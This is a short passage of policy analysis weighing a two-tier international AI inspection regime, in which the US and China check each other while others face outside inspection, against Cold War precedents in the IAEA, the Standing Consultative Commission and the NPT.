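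The United States and China would find it easier to accept an organization that inspected everyone else while the two of them checked each other. Washington and Moscow had roughly this arrangement during the Cold War, when the IAEA inspected states without nuclear weapons and the Standing Consultative Commission dealt with the superpowers' missiles. A similar arrangement for AI could start sooner than a mixed design with inspections for all, and it would not expose American and Chinese companies to staff from dozens of countries. But it would leave the two most advanced AI industries under the weakest form of supervision.

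This arrangement would also mean asking other countries to accept limits that the United States and China enforced on themselves only when both agreed. Most governments eventually accepted a similar inequality in the NPT, partly because of its promises on disarmament and peaceful nuclear technology. India, which had sat on the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty, refused to sign and tested a nuclear device in 1974.
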